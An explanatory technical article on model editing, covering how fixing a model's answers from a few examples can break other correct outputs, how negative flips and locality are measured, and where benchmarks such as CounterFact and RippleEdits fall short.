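# Preventing collateral damage when editing model behaviour from few examples

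## What counts as collateral damage when a model is edited?

Model editing means changing what a trained model does on a small set of inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. Developers use it to fix faults found after training, because retraining a large model from scratch to fix one wrong answer is very expensive. But in most neural networks, every output depends on all the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a change that fixes one answer can make others that were right wrong.

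*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example using a version of T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, that was trained to answer questions. Asked which car company makes the Astra, the model answered "Mahindra". After an edit with one labelled correction, it answered "Opel". It still named the right makers of the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now said that Opel made the Volkswagen Golf and the F-150, although it had correctly answered "Ford" for the F-150 before the edit. A separate correction, which taught the model that Michael Jackson recorded *Thriller*, made it stop crediting AC/DC with *Back in Black*. The paper presents these cases as illustrations of a failure, so they don't show how often it happens.

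The *original model* is the model before the edit, and the developer wants to keep its correct outputs. The Astra question with its label is an *edit example*, and developers usually have only a few of these. The *edit scope* is the set of all inputs for which the edit should change the output, which here includes at least the rewordings of the Astra question. All other inputs are out of scope, including those about the Golf and the F-150. *Collateral damage* is the unwanted changes that the edit causes, especially correct outputs that become incorrect.

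Some technical terms come up throughout. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further, in this setting on the edit examples. Training works by lowering a *loss function*, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the wanted ones. For a language model the usual choice is $-\log p(y|x)$, where $p(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to the wanted answer $y$ on input $x$; the loss is zero when the model is certain of that answer. *Regularisation* is any addition to training that discourages too close a fit to the examples, such as a penalty on large changes to the parameters. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the existing weights and learns a small addition to some of the weight matrices. The addition is "low-rank", the product of two thin matrices, and so has few numbers to learn. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability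 distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

An editing method can add the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs to its loss to penalise drift from the original. The divergence is zero when the outputs are identical.

Penalising KL divergence on randomly sampled, unrelated inputs does not always prevent collateral damage. The Astra edit came from MEND, the method that the 2021 paper introduces. MEND trains a set of small networks in advance to turn the raw fine-tuning update into a more contained one. That training already included the KL penalty, yet the edited model still attributed the Golf to Opel.

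### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers judge edits mainly by three properties. *Reliability* is success on the edit examples themselves, *generality* is success on other in-scope inputs, and *locality* is unchanged output on out-of-scope inputs. The Astra edit was reliable but failed on locality. The same paper also describes an edit that failed on generality. After a correction about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the model answered one rewording of the question correctly but still gave its old wrong answer to the clumsier "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

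An edit can score very high on reliability and generality but very low on locality. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods on the same data, including fine-tuning only the layers that earlier work had picked out as holding facts. On a dataset of made-up facts, this method reached 99.9% reliability and 97.5% generality with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Its locality was 1.0%, meaning that nearly every output supposedly unrelated to the edit had changed.

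Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, trace this form of the problem to Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), who wanted to correct a model's mistake on one sample without disturbing the others. Their paper, *Editable Neural Networks*, asked for reliability, locality and efficiency. It did not yet require generality, although it objected that a lookup table of corrections fails when someone rephrases the input. In one experiment, they made 1,000 separate edits to an image classifier with a 6.3% error rate, each forcing a random label onto a single image. With plain gradient descent, one edit changed the test-set error rate by 3.8 percentage points on average. The best of the standard optimisers reduced this to 1.77 points, and training the classifier beforehand to be easy to edit reduced it to 0.86.

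Later in 2020, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, took up the same problem for batches of facts in language models. Ideally, in their formulation, the model would learn the new facts under a limit on how much the average loss over the other facts could rise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'}\big(L(x';\theta)-L(x';\theta_0)\big)\le\delta$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after the edit, and the sum runs over $n$ training samples that support the unmodified facts. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation, so the paper approximated it by limiting how far the parameters could move, $\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\delta$. Without any limit, fine-tuning learned the new facts but left almost zero accuracy on the unmodified facts.

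*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) then added a test on paraphrases. Later that year, MEND used reliability, locality and generality together in roughly their present meanings. Older papers can use these words differently. For De Cao and colleagues, "reliability" includes leaving the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged, and "generality" means that a method works on models that haven't been prepared for editing. Mazzia and colleagues also list efficacy, paraphrase and specificity as other names for reliability, generality and locality, respectively.

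### Counting flips

The terms for counting damage case by case come from related research on replacing an old version of a model with a new one. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case a *negative flip* when the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The *negative flip rate* (NFR) is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested. The same counts work for an edit, with the original model as the old one and the edited model as the new one.

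Flips and accuracy stand in a simple relation. Of $N$ cases, let $a$ be those that both models get right, $n$ the negative flips and $p$ the positive flips. The original model's accuracy is $(a+n)/N$ and the edited model's is $(a+p)/N$. Subtract one from the other and $a$ drops out:

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{p}{N}-\frac{n}{N}=\text{positive flip rate}-\text{NFR}$$

A change in accuracy is the share of test cases an edit corrects minus the share it breaks, so you can't tell from it how large either share is. For example, if a model gets 800 of 1,000 test cases right before an edit, and the edit breaks 30 of those and corrects 40 others, accuracy rises from 80% to 81%.

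| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong before the edit | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, with a positive flip rate of 4% and a negative flip rate (NFR) of 3%. For someone who relied on the 800 correct answers, 30 of them (3.75%) are now wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, use the share of previously correct outputs that are still correct, which here is 96.25%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the NFR by the new model's error rate, because the NFR can never exceed that rate. Here the result is about 16%, meaning that 30 of the edited model's 190 errors are mistakes the original model did not make.

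Much of the editing literature instead reports *drawdown*, the loss of performance over a test set. Mazzia and colleagues define it as one minus the ratio of the new accuracy to the old. For the table above, drawdown is 1 − 0.81/0.80, or −1.25%, which looks like an improvement.

Flips that cancel out are common when whole models change. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images, which gives an NFR of about 5.2% if the flips split evenly. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that brought smaller gains in performance. Flips can cancel out in edits too, but the rates may be lower because an edited model begins as a copy of the original, while two separately trained networks can end up very different.

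Negative flips do occur in model editing itself, as the F-150 example shows. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) edits models so that they stop reciting memorised text. It reports two next-token predictions (a token is a word or part of a word) that were right before an edit and wrong after it. In both cases, the correct token was the one the edit suppressed. These examples were chosen for their severity and, according to the paper, are not typical.

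A model update can leave users worse off even if it reduces total errors, if it introduces errors where the model used to be right. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, paid participants sorted objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves, so they did better if they learned when the adviser was likely to be wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85%. When the updated adviser made new kinds of error, participants did worse than with no update, since they had to relearn when to trust it. The experiment replaced one adviser with another rather than editing a model from a few examples, but such an edit can also introduce new errors of this sort.

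### Three standards of preservation

A developer who says that an edit "leaves everything else alone" may mean three different things, and papers on editing slide between them.

The strictest standard is that no out-of-scope output changes. Yao and colleagues write it as an equation in which the edited model gives the new answer on in-scope inputs and the original model's answer on all others. De Cao and colleagues defend this standard for models in production, whose existing predictions people may have analysed and tested at length. They also want to preserve the probabilities, because other software may depend on them. A looser standard is that no correct output becomes wrong, which means the NFR is zero. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), which teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions, measures the NFR and sets a limit on it. The loosest standard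 is that average performance holds. Zhu and colleagues' ideal constraint requires this, and drawdown measures it.

Here is how the three treat a single out-of-scope input. The third row is hypothetical, and the others are real outputs from the MEND paper.

| What happens to the output | No output changes | No correct output becomes wrong | Average performance holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right in other words (maker of the Model S: "Tesla Motors", then "Tesla") | Broken | Met | Met |
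| Wrong, then wrong in another way (vice president of Mexico: one wrong name, then another) | Broken | Met | Met |
| Wrong, then right (*Hotel California*: "Don Henley", then "the Eagles") | Broken | Met | Met, with a gain |
| Right, then wrong (maker of the Golf: "Volkswagen AG", then "Opel") | Broken | Broken | Broken, unless gains elsewhere make up for it |

The standards differ most on the third row. The original model credited *Hotel California* to Don Henley, who was one of the Eagles, and the *Thriller* edit left that answer unchanged. If the edit had happened to correct it, the correction would be a violation under the strictest standard, and a KL penalty would work to prevent it. Under the second standard the correction would be harmless, and under the third it could offset the error on *Back in Black*.

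If all three hold exactly, each implies the next: if no output changes, no correct output is lost, and if no correct output is lost, accuracy cannot fall. (In-scope inputs need separate attention, because the edit is supposed to change their outputs.) In practice the three hold only approximately, which weakens the implications. Suppose the original model gave Ford a probability of 51% and Opel 49%, and an edit swaps the two. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008, but the top answer has changed from Ford to Opel.

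For a developer who worries about right answers going wrong, the second standard describes the damage better. Yan and colleagues similarly argue that an updated model should imitate the old one only where the old one is right. Finding out where it is right requires labels. The first standard requires only the original model, which anyone can run on as many unlabelled inputs as they like. Methods therefore often use the first standard as a stand-in for the second, and so preserve the original model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

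Unchanged average performance is, on its own, weak evidence that editing did no damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports that a model given 1,000 edits one after another (*sequential editing*) scored the same as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but became much worse at judging when to believe a document that contradicted its own memory. Its error on that measure rose twentyfold relative to a random disturbance of matched size. That figure comes from a thousand edits, so it doesn't show how much damage a handful would do. Still, the usual tests for even the strictest standard would have missed the change, because they use lists of questions with no accompanying documents.

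### Why a few examples do not fix the scope

The edit examples do not determine which inputs are out of scope, though the discussion so far has treated this as obvious. "What car company makes the Astra? Opel" is consistent with a scope that contains only that exact question, one that includes rewordings, or one that includes questions about other Opel cars. It is also consistent with the scope that the edited T5 model partly adopted, in which any question about who makes a car gets the answer "Opel". A model that behaves in any of these ways can reach the same low loss on the edit example.

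More examples of the same kind, such as a paraphrase of the Astra question, rule out the scope that is too narrow but not the one that is too wide. To rule out the wide one, the developer needs inputs from outside the intended scope, ideally *hard negatives*, which closely resemble the edit examples but should keep their old answers. The F-150 question, with the answer "Ford", is one example.

Resemblance to the edit does not determine which inputs it should affect either. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define an edit's scope as all inputs whose true label the edit affects. After the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the scope includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which has a different answer, and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", which does not mention him. Another edit in their data states that fewer than half of the teams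 in an American football conference reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. They treat the same claim for 1995 to 2017 as out of scope, though a careful reader could object that it follows from the first.

Mitchell and colleagues concede in that paper that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous". To address this, they train the editor on many other edits, supplying both in-scope and out-of-scope inputs for each. Their choice of examples therefore determines the scope.

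When a correction targets a wider behaviour, it is even less clear which other responses should change. For example, a developer might label three of a model's refusals as wrong because the requests were harmless: one about sharpening a kitchen knife, one about killing a stuck computer process, and one about a murder in a novel. These labels don't settle whether the model should now answer a question about hunting knives, or an oddly specific question about poison doses in a novel.

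## Why does fitting a few examples change other outputs?

Even when a developer has settled exactly which outputs should change, the edit examples don't determine the new weights. This problem is called *underdetermination*. Suppose a model's score is linear in its weights, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and there are five edit examples. Each example puts one equation on $w$. If the model has more than five weights, infinitely many settings can satisfy all five equations, and any two of them differ by a vector $v$ with $v\cdot x=0$ on every edit input. On another input $x'$, their scores differ by $v\cdot x'$, which can be anything unless $x'$ is a linear combination of the five edit inputs. Deep networks aren't linear, but their weights outnumber the edit examples by much more. The T5 model in the Astra example has 770 million weights.

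The training procedure therefore determines which solution the model reaches, and small details of the procedure matter. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters repeatedly from the same starting weights and on the same data, changing only the order of the training batches between runs. Across 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, they found 4,223 cases in which a run lost a fact that a reference run had kept throughout, roughly 3% of the cases in which this could have happened. Each run taught the model at least 128 new associations, so the experiment did not test edits from only a few examples. A single edit example has no order to vary, but the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of layers still affect which of many solutions the model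 reaches.

### How one gradient step reaches other inputs

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let $x_e$ be the edit input, $L$ the loss on it as a function of its score, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,L'(f(x_e))\,\nabla_\theta f(x_e)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x_e)$ lists how fast the score on $x_e$ changes with each weight. If the step is small, the score on any other input $x'$ changes by about

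$$\Delta f(x')\approx\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\Delta\theta=-\eta\,L'(f(x_e))\;\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_e)$$

So the score on $x'$ moves in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. Dividing by the change on the edit input itself removes the learning rate and the loss:

$$\frac{\Delta f(x')}{\Delta f(x_e)}\approx\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_e)}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x_e)\|^2}$$

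A ratio of zero means that the output for $x'$ doesn't change, and a ratio of one means that it changes as much as the output for the edit input. Generality and collateral damage both come from this ratio. A developer wants it to be high for a rewording of the Astra question and zero for the question about the F-150.

In a linear model the gradient of the score is the input, so the relation is exact and easy to work out by hand. Let the weights be $w=(1.5,-0.5)$, and let the model answer "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. The edit input $(1,0)$ scores 1.5, so the model answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", and the developer wants the score to fall by 2. Any weight change $(-2,c)$ does that. The smallest has $c=0$, and gradient descent on this one example reaches it because every step is a multiple of $(1,0)$.

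The input $(0.6,0.8)$ scored +0.5 before the edit, which was correct. Its inner product with the edit input is 0.6, so the edit lowers its score by $0.6\times2=1.2$, to −0.7, which is wrong. The input $(0,1)$ has an inner product of zero with the edit input, so its score does not change.

| Input | Original score | After the change (−2, 0) | After the change (−2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edit input | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
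| (0.6, 0.8), correct when positive | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), correct when negative | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The last column shows another solution, with $c=1.5$. It fits the edit example equally well and leaves the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged (methods that protect chosen directions in weight space work this way), but it makes the output for $(0,1)$ wrong. No value of $c$ keeps both outputs correct, because $(0.6,0.8)$ is 0.6 times the edit input plus 0.8 times $(0,1)$. If the edit input and $(0,1)$ both score below zero, $(0.6,0.8)$ must too.

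A model with two weights cannot produce all three of these answers. Large networks can also lack capacity, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that this makes some forgetting unavoidable even when training mixes in old data. But it also finds that when a model has enough capacity and training includes a signal to retain old behaviour, forgetting still depends on how the model is optimised. In the example, if $(0.6,0.8)$ had a third feature of its own, with its own weight, then lowering the first weight by 2 and raising the new one by 1.2 would make the edit without harm. Gradient descent on the edit example would never find this solution, because the edit input lacks the third feature and so training on it never changes that weight.

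Methods that edit a single layer cause the same interference. *Rank-one editing* treats the layer's weight matrix $W$ as a memory in which each input vector, or key $k$, retrieves a value $Wk$. To store a new value for a key $k^*$, it adds $\Lambda(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$ to $W$, where $C$ summarises the keys already in use and $\Lambda$ is a vector fitted to the new value. The output for any other key $k$ changes by $\Lambda$ times $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$, a weighted inner product of the two keys.

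The weighting by $C$ should protect the existing keys. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, argue that it can't fully protect them when part of $k^*$ lies outside their span, as may happen with unfamiliar data. A few examples also give a poor estimate of such a key. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as they assume, halving the error takes four times as many samples. In image classifiers, they report good corrections from a single clean sample when the model had already seen both the clean and the corrupted kind of input in training.

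### What the linear picture leaves out

Language models turn their raw scores, called *logits*, into probabilities through a function called softmax. Ren and Sutherland derived the effect of one training step with this included, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their result for the first token of a response:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\,|\,x')=-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x_e)\;\mathcal{G}(x_e,y_e)+O(\eta^2)$$

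Here $\pi$ is the model's output distribution, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the loss's push on the logits of the edit example, whose desired answer is $y_e$. $\mathcal{K}$ contains the inner products of gradients for every pair of tokens, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the resulting logit changes into log-probability changes on $x'$. Through $\mathcal{A}$, a rise in one logit lowers the probability of every other token, because probabilities must sum to one. For longer answers, *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) adds up these effects over pairs of tokens.

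The formula covers one step, but an edit takes many. The gradients change as the weights move, so $\mathcal{K}$ changes too. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that $\mathcal{K}$ stays nearly fixed only in very wide networks trained with small learning rates. However, Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable when language models are fine-tuned, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a fairly stable $\mathcal{K}$ in a handwritten-digit classifier, while $\mathcal{G}$ gradually changed.

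Su and Zhang measured how small changes to the weights at the start of a run affected the model's preference for each correct answer at the end of the run, 40 steps later. For combinations of weight changes they hadn't used in the measurement, their linear predictions correlated with the actual changes in preference at 0.974 to 0.998. However, five preregistered forecasts of forgetting that they built on the same model failed on new data.

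They attribute the failure to how far the weights moved. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, losing a single fact took a weight change about 18 times the largest one on which they had checked the linear model. They also prove that local measurements underdetermine what happens further away. Two systems can match at the starting weights in value and in any number of derivatives, yet differ in the chance of a given event two steps later. The linear response held over the whole run only under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step, it broke down after about ten steps.

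A model can also retain the knowledge behind an answer after the answer flips. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, while the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

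### Why narrow wins flip first

The *margin* is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. An edit makes the output wrong when it pushes the margin below zero. If an edit disturbs many outputs by similar amounts, those with the smallest margins become wrong first. Continuing to train after the model gets the edit example right, until it is overconfident in the target, increases the disturbance, so outputs with larger margins also become wrong.

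Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, show this happening in FLAN-T5, a language model trained on many tasks. They fine-tuned it on one mistake, a quiz question about kinds of research, and it then got a quite unrelated question wrong: whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates. These are the logits of the first word of the answer, where "not" begins "not duplicates":

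| Word | Quiz question, before and after | Weight-loss question, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Duplicates" | −6.24 → −10.02 | −2.23 → −2.63 |
| "Not" | −6.05 → −9.43 | −2.30 → −2.56 |

Both words fell by more than 3 on the quiz question, which did no harm because neither was likely to be chosen there. About a tenth of that fall carried over to the weight-loss question. "Duplicates" had led by only 0.07 and fell 0.14 further than "not", so the order reversed, though a lead of 0.2 would have been large enough to prevent this.

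Whether an output changes depends on more than its margin. In the two-weight example, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$ both began 0.5 from the boundary, but only one of them moved. Su and Zhang's results suggest that both the margin and the amount of movement matter. For each fact, they compared the margin with a measure of how much the fact's response to weight changes shifted during a run. In all 44,976 pairs of a fact and a run where the margin was larger, the model kept the fact. All the losses were among the remaining pairs, but the model kept the fact in most of those too.

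### Can the casualties be predicted?

In the same 2024 paper, Jin and Ren tried to forecast which correct answers a single repair would break. They used BART0 and two sizes of FLAN-T5, models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, and fixed one error at a time, which is close to the situation of a developer with one edit example. Each repair took 30 steps when they trained all the weights or used LoRA. They then checked a pool of 3,600 examples from 36 tasks that the models had seen in training. A repair typically broke between 1% and 10% of these examples.

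The damage varied greatly by model. When all the weights were trained, a single repair lowered exact-match accuracy on the pool by an average of 8.0% in relative terms for BART0, but only 0.15% for FLAN-T5-large. If repairs also broke at least 1% of examples in FLAN-T5-large, newly correct answers must have offset most of the losses.

Jin and Ren compared several methods for forecasting which examples a repair will break. The simplest flags examples that earlier repairs often broke, regardless of the current repair. Another applies the first-order formula, using the model's last-layer features instead of full gradients. The best one trains a separate network to predict which pairs of examples interfere. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that broke with the share of broken examples that were flagged. A perfect score is 100.

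| Forecasting method | BART0, output layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5-large, output layer trained | FLAN-T5-large, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often earlier repairs broke the example | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| First-order formula on last-layer features | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Learned interference between examples | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

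The formula does well when only the output layer changes, because last-layer features then give the exact gradient inner products. When all the weights change, the features approximate those products poorly, and the formula does worse than a list of fragile examples. On FLAN-T5-large, even the learned forecaster beats that list by only three points. On BART0, the forecaster's advantage also shrinks, to about 50 against 46, on kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

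In the follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) moved from single errors to whole tasks. They fine-tuned OLMo models on each of 85 tasks and measured the damage to about 140,000 documents from the models' training data. An approximation that gives each document a fixed fragility and each task a fixed strength explained more than half of the variance in the damage, and adding two more patterns of this kind raised that to at least 69%. Newer and more capable model families had more complicated patterns.

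Similarity between the task and the document explained almost none of the forgetting. The inner product of their gradients, the quantity in the derivation above, had a correlation of 0.06 with actual forgetting, and similarity of wording did no better. This is probably because the derivation describes one small step from the starting weights, and learning a task takes many steps.

Jin and Ren predicted the damage better by using an approach from film-recommendation services. After training on a new task, they measured the damage on 30 documents or examples, then predicted the rest from tasks that had caused similar damage. On OLMo-7B-Instruct, this reached an F1 of 58.2 in forecasting which correct answers would become wrong, against 6.4 for random guessing. But a model that only adds a score for how fragile each example is to a score for how damaging each task is reached 55.8. Forecasters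 therefore seem to learn mostly which answers are fragile in general, and much less about which answers a particular update endangers.

Su and Zhang have the more modest aim of listing facts that will probably survive an update. Using their most cautious bound on the chance of forgetting, computed before the training runs it covers, they classed 24% of the facts as safe, and the model forgot none of these in 34,256 checks. A looser bound classed 81% as safe but failed in 14 of the 112 conditions. The measurements took as much compute as 38 training runs at the median, so the method makes sense for an update that someone will repeat many times. For one small edit, it takes less compute to make the edit and test the result.

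The broadest negative result concerns new releases of whole models, not small edits. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It covered five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case. The tests were multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). On MMLU-Pro, between 7% and 12% of all questions were negative flips (answered correctly by the old version but not the new one) in the five main updates, including one that left accuracy almost unchanged.

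The study tested which measurements, taken while the models answer, could identify flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Some measurements use one version's confidence, the margin between its top two options, or how widely its attention spreads over the input. Others compare the two versions by the KL divergence between their outputs, the change in the likelihood they give to a fixed answer, or the change in their internal representations. Each measurement is scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen non-flip, so 0.5 is chance.

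| Test | New version's confidence alone (AUROC) | Change in AUROC from adding token-level KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.08 to +0.23 |
| MBPP | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.11 |

The ranges cover the five main updates. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence alone reached 0.82 to 0.85. Output KL divergence scored higher, but that result is nearly circular because any changed answer to a question the old version got right is a flip. On the other tests, the most useful signal depended on the task and the update, and combining signals rarely beat the best single one. The HumanEval figures are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips.

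The study also found that the old version's low confidence predicted later flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. The AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, the latter little better than guessing. A long answer can go wrong at many points, so its average confidence may be a poor guide to the confidence at its weakest point.

In three cases they chose after seeing the results, Sheng and Lu also sent the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk back to the old version. Using signals that compare versions, this caught 27% to 31% of the flips, but it also undid some of the new version's corrections, and accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 percentage points. With an edit, the two models are much closer and the developer knows which example caused the change, so the same signals could work better or worse for edits.

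## How is collateral damage measured, and what do common tests miss?

Nobody can reliably predict which outputs an edit will break, so a developer has to make the edit and then test it. The test inputs, called a *control set*, are not used to make the edit. Control inputs close to the edit, such as a question about another car, reveal different kinds of damage than distant ones, such as a page of encyclopedia text.

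### Hard negatives and neighbouring facts

The closest controls are hard negatives. The F-150 question, for instance, detects an edit that has taught the model to say "Opel" whenever someone asks about a car maker. But a developer who writes hard negatives by hand tests only the similarities they think of. When Jin and Ren repaired a quiz answer, the edit broke the model's answer to the weight-loss question, which few people would have thought to test.

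Benchmarks produce near controls automatically. CounterFact, one of the most widely used, contains 21,919 false statements, such as that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. Researchers edit a model to assert one of these statements. Because the statement is false, they can tell that the new answer came from the edit and not from the original training. Each statement comes with *neighbourhood prompts* about other people or things for which the old answer is true, such as a prompt about Montesquieu's native language. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model gives the old answer (here "French") a higher probability than the new one ("English").

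This score detects when a new answer spreads to similar subjects. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) describe two gaps. The score compares only two words, so an edit that makes "Italian" the most likely answer still passes if "French" stays ahead of "English". Its prompts also never mention the subject of the edit. In one example, they used ROME, a rank-one method that changes a single layer, to make GPT-2-medium place the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

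Their harder version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then has to complete a sentence about Montesquieu's. These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J after single edits:

| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 0.79 | 0.54 |
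| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT (like ROME, but spread over several layers) | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because language models are more likely to produce words that have just appeared in the text. The drop between columns therefore overstates the damage from editing, and the fair comparison is with the unedited model in the same column. ROME scores 0.04 below the unedited model on CounterFact and 0.30 below it on CounterFact+. For MEMIT, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.23. Fine-tuning's gap grows only from 0.04 to 0.09, which moves it from joint worst to best of the three methods, though it handles rewordings of the edit less well than the other two.

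Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-word distributions, which covers words other than the old and new answers. For MEMIT, the divergence was about eleven times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact, compared with 1.6 times for fine-tuning. They found the Louvre problem by inspecting outputs by hand, so there may well be other triggers that nobody has noticed.

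### Facts that follow from the edit

If a model is edited to place the Louvre in Rome, it should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six kinds of test: logical generalisation, two kinds of composition, subject aliasing, preservation and relation specificity. The composition tests combine the edited fact with another, for example by asking which country the Louvre is in. Subject aliasing tests refer to the subject by another name. Preservation and relation specificity tests cover facts that should stay the same, such as the year the museum opened.

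The RippleEdits paper found that prominent editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently. A simple method that puts the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, did best. According to *RIPPLECOT*, models did worst on composition, which takes two steps of reasoning. The RippleEdits benchmark draws its facts from Wikidata, a public database with many gaps, so it does not list every consequence of an edit.

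Tests for unchanged outputs miss cases where an edit should have changed a related answer but didn't. If the model said "France" before the edit and still says "France" when the edit implies a different country, the test counts this as a success, not a negative flip, even though the model now contradicts itself. A developer who builds a control set from neighbouring facts therefore has to remove those the edit should change, or update their expected answers. Otherwise, edits that change too little will score too well.

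### Unrelated questions and how to score them

The standard locality test for factual edits uses questions unrelated to the edit, often from a question-answering dataset called ZsRE. One benchmark pairs an edit about the photographer Grete Stern's spouse with a question about when London's clock tower was built. Such questions detect indiscriminate damage, but they seldom resemble the inputs that an edit is most likely to disturb. The usual scoring method is also poor.

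Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the ZsRE questions before any edit and had another language model judge the answers. Only about 33% agreed with the dataset's. On the other two-thirds, the model had no correct answer for an edit to destroy. Even where the answers agreed, they matched the dataset's wording in only 0.5% of cases, since a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

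Many tests avoid the problem of wording with *teacher forcing*. The model predicts each token of the reference answer after reading the correct tokens before it, and the score is the share it predicts correctly. But a model that has just read "Massachusetts" is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. In the same experiment, the unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. With only three points between known and unknown facts, the score is a poor way to tell whether an edit has destroyed a fact.

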